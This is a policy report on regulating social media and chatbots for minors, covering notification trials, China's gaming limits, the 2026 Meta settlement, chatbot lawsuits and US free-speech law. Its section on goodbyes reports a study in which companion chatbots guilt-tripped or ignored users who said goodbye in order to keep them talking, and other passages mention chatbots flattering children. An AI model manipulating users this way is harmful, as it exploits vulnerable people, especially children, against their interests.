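Some experimental evidence supports reducing notifications. In a 2019 trial by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, people who received their phone notifications in three daily batches for two weeks felt less stressed and more in control than those who got them as usual. Those who received none were more anxious about missing something. The participants were adults, but the result suggests that the timing of notifications matters as well as their number.

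Hiding like counts had less effect than many people expected. The idea was reasonable, because a 2020 experiment by Hae Yeon Lee and colleagues had shown that teenagers randomly assigned to receive fewer likes than others felt more rejected. Instagram began testing hiding other people's like counts in 2019. In 2021 it made this an option instead of the default, and its head, Adam Mosseri, said that it had less effect than the company had expected on how people felt and how much they used the app. Users could still see their own like counts, so teenagers still knew when their posts got few likes.

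### China's limits on gaming

China's limits go much further than any of these measures. From November 2019, under-18s could play online games for only 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8pm to 9pm, on Fridays, weekends and public holidays only. Players must register with an official identity number, and the game logs minors out when their time ends.

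Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, examined 7.04 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion player profiles, from the eleven weeks before China's 2019 playtime limit and the eleven weeks after. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week, defined as more than four hours a day on six days, rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Countries without such a limit, including Sweden and Poland, had larger increases over the same period, so the limit probably did not cause the rise.

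This study is weaker evidence against the limit than its size suggests, because the data did not include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, said minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players and they had all stopped, heavy play would have fallen from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Normal week-to-week variation was much larger. The limit could therefore have worked on nearly every minor without showing up in the data, though Zendle and colleagues think an ineffective policy is the most plausible explanation. Many of the games also came from small developers, which may have enforced the rule less strictly than Tencent.

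Studies that did identify minors found that the 2021 limit reduced their playing time. Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, surveyed 2,715 children with an average age of nearly 11. Their reported play fell from 60 minutes a day to 44, and 93.6% said they complied. Those answers are somewhat inconsistent, since 44 minutes a day is about five hours a week and the rule normally allows three. Offline games, which the rule doesn't cover, may explain some of the difference.

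Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* compared 16- and 17-year-olds with people just old enough to be exempt from the gaming limit. Among high school students, minors' internet use fell by 56 minutes a day relative to the adults', from an average of 259 minutes. But Wang found no measurable improvement in study time, grades or health, and reported wellbeing declined slightly. The survey included fewer than a thousand people of high school age in each round, so it could have missed small gains. The published article (2026) describes compliance as substantial but incomplete. Surveys cited by Wang found that about a third of minors used a parent's account to get around the limit.

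Wang's *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* also found substitution in mobile app data, with the use of social media and e-books rising as gaming fell.

China's limit logs children out and is backed by identity checks on everyone. It reduced use substantially, while TikTok's prompt, which children could dismiss, hardly affected use. But even the strict limit did not produce the better grades and health that the Chinese government wanted.

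### The equivalent features in a chatbot

Chatbot companies can copy some engagement features, such as notifications, directly from social media. Other features have only a loose equivalent in chatbots, and a few have none.

| Feature of a feed | Nearest counterpart in a chatbot | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking based on past behaviour | Memory of what the user has disclosed | Memory changes what the chatbot writes, not just which item comes next |
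| Endless scrolling and autoplay | A question at the end of each reply | A text chatbot normally waits for the user to type |
| Likes | Flattery | The product itself supplies the approval, in unlimited amounts |
| Notifications | Unprompted messages from a persona | The message can refer to something private, such as a bad day at school |
| Streaks that end if the user misses a day | A persona that expresses need | The user may feel she has hurt someone, not just lost a score |
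| No close equivalent | Pleas when the user says goodbye | A feed doesn't get a goodbye to respond to |
| Posts that disappear after a day | None | Replies usually stay in the conversation |

The differences between social media and chatbots affect which rules will work. Platforms can hide like counts, but there is no count to hide when a chatbot tells a child that her poem is brilliant. A regulator would have to limit the praise itself, which is much harder to define.

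Memory is also harder to regulate than ranking because users value it for its own sake. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that it gives users a sense of a shared past. They recommend letting users control what a companion remembers and helping them leave. The problems users described included changes to an app and interruptions in service. Keeping memory off for new users is therefore likely to be gentler than removing it from a teenager who is already attached.

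### Experiments on goodbyes, breaks and crisis referrals

The clearest evidence on a chatbot engagement feature concerns how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six companion apps for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). In roughly four in ten, the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for instance by making them feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six apps never did this, so a company can evidently offer a companion without these tactics.

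De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective one led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye as they did after a neutral farewell, though most people stop soon after an ordinary goodbye, so the baseline was small. They stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the needier replies made them more inclined to give up the app. The experiments show that the tactic changes behaviour, at least for a few minutes, but they did not measure loneliness or sleep, or include children.

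Break reminders have much less support. There seems to be no published trial of them on a companion chatbot, and the nearest evidence, from TikTok, is discouraging. Britain nevertheless plans to make chatbots introduce breaks for under-18s, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). If a "break" means that the chatbot stops replying for a while, it would be closer to China's limit than to TikTok's prompt and more likely to reduce use. It would also need an exception for children in crisis, so that the chatbot doesn't stop replying just after a child mentions suicide.

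The most relevant trial of crisis referrals comes from Koko, a mental health app. Adam Jaroszewski and colleagues reported in 2019 that only about a fifth of users in crisis said they were very likely to use the referrals they received. Many said they just wanted to chat. The app then asked some users, chosen at random, what was stopping them and responded to that obstacle. These users were 23% more likely than the others to report using a crisis service. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, so the effect is uncertain, but the trial suggests that a phone number alone is a weak safeguard.

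The practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed also preferred replies that asked about the young person's situation, explained the risks and directed her towards someone she trusted. These are expert judgements of single replies and don't show what happened to anyone afterwards.

The evidence on making chatbots less human-like is better, because the trial by Kirk and colleagues linked adults' attachment to how friendly the chatbot was. This supports limits on how companies design personas.

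### Checking a product whose replies vary

A regulator can check a privacy default on social media in a few minutes by creating an account for a 14-year-old and trying to view it from a stranger's account. The result is the same each time unless the company changes the software. Some chatbot rules are just as easy to check. Notifications, time limits and stored memory depend on the software around the model, so the regulator can see whether they are on or off.

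A rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye applies to the model's output, which varies between conversations. Suppose a persona pleads in 2% of goodbyes. A tester who says goodbye 50 times has about a 36% chance of seeing no pleading. She would need about 150 goodbyes without any pleading to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2%, and about 300 to be as confident that it was below 1%.

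Those 300 conversations would cover only one situation. The persona might behave well with a cheerful 17-year-old and badly with a lonely 13-year-old, or badly only after several hundred messages. Testing ten characters with four kinds of simulated teenager at three conversation lengths would require 36,000 conversations, or 300 for each combination. Software could conduct most of them and flag the suspicious ones for people to read. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, people would have to review up to 360 false alarms, plus a sample of the unflagged conversations to see what the software had missed.

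Such tests would also have to:

- run over several simulated days, so that the chatbot's memory has time to build up;
- count whole conversations rather than single replies, because a persona that pleads once is likely to do so again in the same conversation;
- begin again whenever the company changes the model, with a record of which version each test used.

The main weakness of these tests is that they rely on simulated teenagers. Cha and colleagues note that prompts meant to imitate children often read like adults' writing, and a chatbot may respond differently to a real 13-year-old. Regulators would also need a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, to check whether the tests resemble actual use.

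### Which rules have evidence behind them

The best-supported rule is that protections should be on by default, because defaults protect far more children than optional tools do. Evidence for quiet hours at night is weaker but consistent, and it should also apply to a persona's unprompted messages, since they make the phone buzz in the same way. There is good behavioural evidence for banning manipulative pleas to stay when a child says goodbye, and children would lose little because the pleas give them nothing useful.

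Limits on chatbots' memory and flattery could plausibly help minors but are largely untested on them. They also have drawbacks, since memory helps a chatbot pick up where a student left off, and a discouraged child may need some praise. The case for dismissible break reminders is the weakest, because they had almost no effect in the best available test. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) also considers the effect of laws against addictive design uncertain.

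There is no good evidence that any of these rules made children happier or healthier. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) found that social media companies offer little evidence that their safety features reduce risks. Yet the TikTok case shows that a company can measure how a feature changes children's use, and that the public may learn the result only because a state sues. A law could require chatbot companies to publish such tests whenever they introduce a safeguard for minors, including tests in which the safeguard made no difference.

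## Whether lawsuits changed the products

In 2026 two American juries found against Meta, and in August the company agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. The lawsuits have achieved more than Congress has, but most of the agreed changes aren't due until 2027, over three years after the states sued. Chatbot companies changed their products much sooner, often within weeks of a lawsuit, though mostly through policies they can reverse.

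### How plaintiffs got past Section 230

For years, Section 230 blocked most suits over harm to children on social media. If a mother sued over posts praising starvation that Instagram had shown her daughter, a court would probably dismiss the claim because other people had written the posts. Lawyers therefore began to sue over the company's own conduct, arguing that it had designed a dangerous product and failed to warn anyone about it.

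An important precedent concerned a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young men died in a 2017 crash after driving at more than 100 miles an hour, allegedly to record a high speed on the filter. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue because Snap had built the filter and the claim didn't depend on anything a user had posted.

Lawyers can frame a design claim as product liability or negligence. Under California product liability law, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer design the company could have used. A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care. The choice matters because courts disagree about whether an app is legally a "product". In 2023 the judge in charge of the Los Angeles cases rejected the product liability claims but allowed the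 negligence claims.

A feed's design is also hard to separate from the posts in it. In November 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each alleged defect separately. She let families sue over weak age checks, weak parental controls and accounts that were hard to delete. But she held that Section 230 protected the companies from claims about endless feeds, recommendation algorithms and the lack of time limits or night-time blocks, because those concern how a service publishes other people's material.

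State attorneys general could also argue that Meta had misled the public about the risks, a claim about Meta's own statements. In June 2026 the court refused to end the states' case without a trial, according to the California Attorney General's Office (*Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win*, 2026).

### The first verdicts

K.G.M., a young Californian who said she had become hooked on YouTube and Instagram as a child, brought the first individual case to reach a jury. It was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar cases are worth. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million. Snap and TikTok had settled before the trial, Daily Journal reports. The verdict is now on appeal.

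The $6 million award doesn't require either company to change anything, and Meta takes in that much about every 16 minutes. The verdict matters more as a guide to what other claims might cost. If 2,000 similar plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion.

After its investigators posed as children on Meta's platforms, New Mexico accused the company of misleading the public about safety and exposing children to sexual exploitation. In March, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law and set the penalty at $5,000 each, or $375 million in total. The state didn't have to prove that Meta had caused a particular child's illness to obtain these penalties.

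In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the harm to young people in the state and to make five years of changes, some of which cover AI chatbots. That brought the total to $942 million, less than two days of Meta's revenue.

A third case might have shown whether schools can recover the cost of dealing with students' social media use. Breathitt County Schools in Kentucky sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, but all four settled before a trial planned for June. The next federal test trial is due in February 2027. In August TikTok was completing settlements in three other cases close to trial, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Finalizing Trio of Settlements in Addiction Litigation* (2026).

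### What Meta agreed to change

The largest settlement came from the states' federal case, which went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were presenting their claims first, and the trial was expected to last through October. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled on 26 August with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories.

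The settlement was a consent judgment, which a court can enforce. Gonzalez Rogers questioned lawyers about its details and approved it the same day for the 29 states in the federal case, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The other states need their own judgments before Meta pays them. PPC Land (2026), which reviewed the judgment and its exhibits, describes two sets of terms.

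| | Basic terms | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app and two hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Duration of the limits | Five years | Up to ten years |
| Payments | About $12.2 billion over ten years | About $5 billion more, if rivals also accept comparable payments |

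Only a parent can relax the daily limit, so teenagers can't dismiss it as they could TikTok's 60-minute prompt. But messaging doesn't count towards the two hours, and neither do videos of at least 22 minutes, which teenagers could still watch after reaching the limit. American teenagers who use social media daily average at least 2.8 hours across all services, so a two-hour limit on two apps will probably affect only those apps' heaviest users.

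Meta must also hide like counts by default, mute most notifications during school hours and at night, and offer teenagers a feed in date order. It must interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day.

The age assurance terms are unusually precise. An age-checking system that Meta buys from another company may misclassify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Meta's own methods may misclassify up to 14% and 7% of these groups after the first year, and up to 10% and 5% after the second. The limits apply only to minors misclassified as adults, so Meta could meet them partly by misclassifying more adults as minors. If Meta hasn't assessed a new user's age after 14 days, it must treat the user as a teenager.

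An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, with access to its staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, warns that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (quoted in Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Parents may therefore never learn whether the limits worked.

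It is too early to know, because the interruptions and the date-ordered feed are not due until late December 2026, many of the other changes until February 2027, and the age assurance system until August 2027. A child who was 13 when the states sued in October 2023 will be about 16 when the first changes arrive.

### Whether the settlement covers chatbots

The settlement's main terms concern Facebook and Instagram, and none of them governs what Meta's chatbots may say to a teenager. Because messaging doesn't count towards the daily two-hour limit, a teenager who has reached it might still be able to use a chatbot through Instagram's messages, unless Meta blocks this for other reasons.

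Snap, TikTok and YouTube are on the list of rivals that must adopt equivalent limits. A new social app can be added if it attracts at least five million American teenagers a month who use it for half an hour a day on average. The rules explicitly exclude apps that are mainly AI chatbots, however popular they become. The parties presumably wanted to compare similar products, but the exclusion leaves out a service that teenagers might turn to when Instagram locks them out.

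The Center for Digital Democracy, an American group that campaigns on digital marketing, objects that Meta's practices have changed since 2023. It says AI can now work out what influences a young person and deliver ads inside a chatbot conversation, where they may not look like ads. States could still bring new cases. The settlement preserves claims from investigations listed in a letter from Colorado's attorney general, but the letter isn't attached, so it is unclear whether any of those investigations concern chatbots.

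### Payments that depend on competitors

Meta will pay at most about $17.1 billion over ten years, or $1.71 billion a year. That is about 0.85% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), or about 0.6% without the payments that depend on rivals. The Center for Digital Democracy puts the maximum at roughly ten days of profit a year.

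Meta said in a court filing that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible. Laws that impose a penalty for each violation, as New York's chatbot law does, can produce totals this large when a company has millions of users.

Daphne Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose particular rules on its competitors. The states can earn about $5 billion if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept equivalent limits and the most profitable of them also pay comparable sums. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another. This is a reasonable case for common rules, but Meta would also benefit if its rivals became less attractive to teenagers.

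TikTok has since settled with Alabama, a month after Alabama and other states settled with Meta. Keller reports that Alabama will get $116.2 million at first and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. She considers TikTok's promises weak compared with Meta's, so the deal may not count as equivalent. It could even weaken Meta's own terms because, according to Bansal and Hendrix, a state that gives a competitor a more favourable deal on comparable claims must adjust its agreement with Meta to match.

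### The critics and the states' reply

David Greene of the EFF called Meta's settlement a bad deal for teenagers and for all social media users. Other critics summarised by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) say stronger age checks could threaten privacy and anonymity, and that some of the changes would be unconstitutional if a law required them. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which also represents families in chatbot cases, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents and too little on changing the algorithms that keep children on the apps.

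Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, told Fortune (2026) that the settlement was weaker than what his state had won. New Mexico's $942 million comes to about $450 per resident, while California's guaranteed $1.5 billion comes to about $39. New Mexico's court order also covers chatbots. However, Meta agreed to the settlement, whereas an appeals court could reduce or overturn what New Mexico won at trial.

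California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded to complaints about the money in the Meta settlement by calling the changes to the company's business practices "the priceless part" (interview excerpt in Grabien, *California AG Applauds Landmark META Settlement*). He also said the states would not be satisfied until they had dealt with the whole industry (OPB, *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'*, 2026). The states and Meta told the court in a joint motion that the process was fair because experienced lawyers on both sides had litigated for years and had begun the trial (published by the Oregon Department of Justice, 2026).

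The states' best argument for settling may be that a trial could have produced less. Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred families' claims over the lack of time limits and night-time blocks, which are now the settlement's main terms. After New Mexico won in court, the judge did order time limits, but that order is more exposed on appeal than a settlement. But Keller warns that states can use private deals to obtain restrictions that the Constitution would not let them impose by law, and that the users affected have no real chance to object.

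The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that people should judge the settlement by whether young people become measurably safer, and that legislation could have a more lasting effect. Even if the limits work, most will expire after five years unless Meta's rivals adopt them too.

### Suing over a chatbot's own words

Section 230 should be a weaker defence for chatbot companies, because their own models write the replies. If a teenager creates a persona and it tells her not to confide in her mother, the company's model still composed that sentence. A company might argue that a user wrote the persona or prompted the reply, or that the chatbot was quoting a website, and these arguments could succeed in some cases.

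The most important ruling so far came in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI and Google. The companies asked the court to dismiss it, and on 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims continue. Character.AI had not relied on Section 230 in its request, so she didn't decide whether that law protects chatbots.

Character.AI relied mainly on the First Amendment. Courts had previously rejected suits that blamed suicides on a rock song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, and the company argued that conversations with its characters deserved similar protection. Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she wasn't ready to hold at that stage of the case that the model's output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words that a language model strings together should count as speech.

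Conway also treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She let claims against Google continue, partly because Google had allegedly supplied technology the app depended on. This was encouraging for other families because it suggested they might be able to sue a large company that helped build a chatbot as well as the start-up that ran it.

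The ruling's legal weight is limited. Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true, and other courts don't have to follow her. Because the case settled in January 2026, no appeals court will review her reasoning. In its February 2026 order in the ChatGPT cases, the California court addressed only how to group the suits, not whether OpenAI's chatbot was defective or whether its replies were protected speech.

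Design and expression are even harder to separate in a chatbot than in a feed. A lawyer can criticise endless scrolling without mentioning any particular video, but a chatbot's training affects every sentence it writes. If a family says a model agreed too readily with a suicidal boy, the company can reply that the family is objecting to the chatbot's words rather than its design. Families should find it easier to defend claims about memory, unprompted messages, age checks or the failure to end a conversation, because these concern the software around the model.

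Families must also prove causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide, but they make exceptions, especially when the death was foreseeable. In California, a jury in a negligence case generally asks whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it wasn't the only one. The Raines could argue that OpenAI foresaw the danger because its software had allegedly flagged Adam's messages, while OpenAI can point to ChatGPT's referrals and his alleged misuse of the product.

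Safer alternatives may be easier to prove for chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues found one companion app that never pressed users to stay, and Character.AI kept operating after it ended open-ended chat for minors. A family could cite either example. American courts often bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but they may allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

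New Mexico's approach is probably the one best suited to chatbots. A state can have an investigator pose as a 13-year-old, compare the chatbot's replies with the company's safety claims, and seek a penalty for each violation without proving what caused a death. The states suing OpenAI over its age ratings are already using part of this approach. The approach would be less useful against a company that made no misleading promises, unless state law also prohibited the conduct itself.

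Some chatbot companies may be unable to pay large verdicts. The winning bid for Character.AI's business was worth just over $32 million, not enough to pay six awards the size of K.G.M.'s. A bankruptcy filing generally pauses private suits, and families may have to share whatever is left with other creditors. A large verdict is therefore a more credible threat to Google or OpenAI than to a small companion app, which might close before a trial and reappear under another owner.

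Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children. But by its own terms, the consent judgment doesn't set a standard of care and isn't a precedent in states outside the deal. A chatbot company can use the settlement to gauge what a lawsuit might cost, but a court couldn't simply apply Meta's two-hour limit to ChatGPT.

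### What the public loses when cases settle

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents during discovery, the stage before trial when each side must share relevant evidence. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which showed that the company understood the risks to minors.

Much of this evidence becomes public only if there is a trial. In Los Angeles, K.G.M.'s lawyers questioned Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, before a jury. In Oakland, jurors had heard from witnesses including two whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert when the settlement ended the trial, according to Daily Journal. Zuckerberg had also been due to testify there, but the settlement spared him from doing so, as Gazetteer SF's *Meta's $17 billion settlement doesn't resolve the issue of social media addiction* points out.

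Settlements in chatbot cases have kept more information from the public, because they came before any jury had heard evidence. When Garcia and the other families settled, the public lost the chance to learn how Character.AI had tested its characters' responses to suicidal users, what its staff knew about heavy use by minors, and whether managers had rejected proposed safeguards. Without a trial, it is also hard to judge the company's claim that Setzer edited some of the replies himself.

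Families can have good reasons to settle. A trial could expose a dead child's most private conversations, take years and end in defeat. Families shouldn't have to go through one just to inform the public. State attorneys general have less reason to accept secrecy, because they sue on the public's behalf and aren't protecting their own child's privacy.

As part of its settlement, Meta says it will set up an independent research foundation and share data from users who consent, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals. That could help researchers study wellbeing, but it doesn't replace published audits or internal documents. In a chatbot settlement, a state could require the company to publish its safety tests, the share of teenage accounts flagged for self-harm, and what happened after each type of intervention, with names and conversations removed.

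## What US free-speech law lets governments require

Meta accepted limits in its settlement that a state might not be able to impose by law. Companies can challenge a statute that imposes such limits by arguing that it violates the First Amendment, which bars governments from restricting freedom of speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok, has brought most of these challenges. A Georgia court observed in 2025 that NetChoice had challenged at least eight other state laws meant to protect minors online and that judges had blocked nearly all of them, according to the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Since then, appeals courts have sided with the states more often.

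### How courts choose a test

A court first asks whether a law restricts speech and, if so, whether the restriction depends on what the speech says. The answers determine how much the government has to prove.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on the subject or message of speech | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
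| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its message | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law doesn't affect speech rights | A reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose |

A noise limit on concerts applies to every song, so it would normally face intermediate scrutiny. A ban on songs about drugs would face strict scrutiny, because an official would have to listen to the lyrics to apply it. The choice of test usually decides the case. Governments often pass intermediate scrutiny, but *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) describes strict scrutiny as "typically fatal".

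Most rulings so far are preliminary. NetChoice asks a judge to suspend a law while the case continues, and the judge decides only whether NetChoice is likely to win. NetChoice has also tended to challenge whole laws rather than their effect on particular companies, which the Supreme Court made harder in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Court sent challenges to two states' social media laws back to the lower courts and criticised the challengers for attacking the laws so broadly, according to the America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026).

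### How one California law fared

Courts can apply different free-speech tests to different rules in the same statute. California's SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media, is an example. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on it unanimously in September 2025.

The law makes children's accounts private by default, so strangers can't see or reply to their posts. Because the rule applies whatever the posts say, the court used intermediate scrutiny and let it stand.

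The law also required platforms to hide like counts from minors unless a parent agreed. Because the rule singled out one kind of information about a post, the court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the rule. Meta later agreed to much the same rule in its settlement with the states.

The third rule bars personalised feeds for minors without a parent's consent. The court found that NetChoice lacked standing (the right to sue) over this rule, because whether a feed expresses a company's own views depends on how its algorithm works, and a trade group can't easily prove that for all its members. Meta, TikTok and Google responded in November 2025 by suing in their own names (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*, 2025), so the rule may still be struck down.

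### Age checks and parental consent

States have the most freedom to require age checks for sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check that users are adults. Minors have no right to see this material, and the court reasoned that a state's power to keep it from them includes the power to require proof of age. It treated the burden on adults as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny.

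Social media is harder to restrict because most of what minors see there is speech they have a right to see. Mississippi requires all users to verify their age before using common social media sites and requires minors to get a parent's consent (NHPR's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025)). In August 2025 the Supreme Court declined to suspend the law while a legal challenge continued. No justice dissented, but Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025)), so the order is weak evidence that the law will survive.

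Ohio won a fuller victory in June 2026. Under its law, platforms likely to be used by under-16s must get a parent's consent before a child opens an account. Judge Eric Clay of the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three nearby states, applied strict scrutiny because the law treats a site's subject matter and music as factors in whether children are likely to use it, and exempts comment sections on news sites. He still upheld the law, reasoning that Ohio had good evidence of harm and that parents can't supervise accounts they don't know about.

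Much of the disagreement about this ruling is over how much evidence a state needs. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state couldn't show a direct causal link to harm. Clay accepted research that found a "potentially significant connection" between social media and conditions such as depression, although he acknowledged that much of it showed only correlation. Calvert argues that this misapplies *Brown*. Masnick (2026) objects in *Moral Panic Beats First Amendment In Sixth Circuit's Ohio Social Media Ruling* that the Surgeon General's report Ohio relied on does not itself establish causation.

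The objection is strong, because the research on social media's average effects is mixed and Clay's standard would let a state rely on evidence that the Court in *Brown* probably would have rejected. His opinion is also a fragile precedent. One colleague agreed only with the result, and the other, Kevin Ritz, agreed that strict scrutiny applied but thought the law failed it. In October NetChoice previewed a petition to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

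Trial judges elsewhere have continued to block similar laws. In February 2026, one suspended Virginia's default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, less than two months after it took effect (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). In April, another blocked an Arkansas law (Axios, *Court temporarily blocks state's social media law*, 2026). In June, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rule but left in place a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor a child's posts and messages (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).

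The Virginia case matters directly for chatbots, because Adam's Law in California will set default time limits for children who use them. The Nebraska ruling is more favorable to lawmakers who want parental controls.

A Texas law already affects access to chatbots by requiring app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps. Students and an industry group sued, and a trial judge blocked the law in December 2025, but on 6 July 2026 the Supreme Court refused to stop Texas from enforcing it (Scripps News' *Supreme Court lets Texas enforce app download age verification law* (2026)). While the lawsuits continue, a 15-year-old in Texas probably needs a parent's permission to download the ChatGPT app, though this law doesn't stop her from opening the website.

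### Design codes and vague wording

California's design code, modelled on the British one, has been in court since 2022 and has reached the Ninth Circuit twice. In 2024 the court blocked a requirement that companies report on how their services might harm children and make plans to reduce those risks. It reasoned that the requirement would make companies give opinions on harmful content and act as censors for the state.

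The second ruling, the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), came on 12 March and was more favourable to the state. The court lifted the block on the code as a whole and on its requirement to estimate users' ages, because NetChoice had not shown what the law would do across the full range of services it covers. But it kept the block on rules about children's data and manipulative design, because it found that phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being did not make clear what companies could not do.

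This is a separate constitutional objection, and a law can fail it even if the state has a good reason to regulate. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that other states' codes contain the same terms and that California's code may remain unenforceable for some time. Johnson (2026), who filed a brief for Common Sense Media supporting the code, is more optimistic. Her article, *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, emphasises how often the court has rejected NetChoice's arguments. Her optimism is reasonable for age estimation and privacy defaults, but less so for broad duties to avoid harm.

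The next test may come from Vermont, whose design code is due to take effect at the start of 2027. NetChoice has challenged the code's duty of care and its requirement for "proportionate" age assurance, which it says the law doesn't clearly define (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). NetChoice also sued in November over New York's SAFE for Kids Act (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*).

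New York's chatbot law could also be challenged as vague, since it bans flattery without defining it. California's Adam's Law is open to a different challenge because it requires risk assessments somewhat like the reports the Ninth Circuit blocked. California could reply that a chatbot company would be assessing its own product rather than judging other people's posts.

### Warning labels

The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make companies speak. Colorado required social media platforms to show minors a message about the health effects of social media after an hour's use in a day, or during use between 10pm and 6am. In November 2025 Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in *NetChoice v. Weiser*. He treated it as compelled speech and found it probably failed strict scrutiny.

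The state's appeal has been before the Tenth Circuit since December 2025, according to NetChoice's (2026) complaint against a similar law in Minnesota. NetChoice has since sued over warning labels in California (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*) and New York (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*).

Courts apply a lighter test to some required disclosures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments can require businesses to state plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Health warnings about social media fit this test poorly because researchers still disagree about the harm.

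### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

A court has to decide whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies before it can apply any of these tests to them. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's replies are protected when it defended itself against families' claims, and the judge declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case.

The argument for treating chatbot output as protected speech starts with the people who shape it. A company's employees decide what a model should refuse and what tone it should take, and users write characters and prompts. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said platforms engage in expression when they choose which posts to show and how to arrange them. A company could argue that training a model involves similar choices.

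Users may have free-speech rights even if the software has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from abroad without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Likewise, a law that stopped ChatGPT from discussing abortion or criticising the president would limit what its users could learn.

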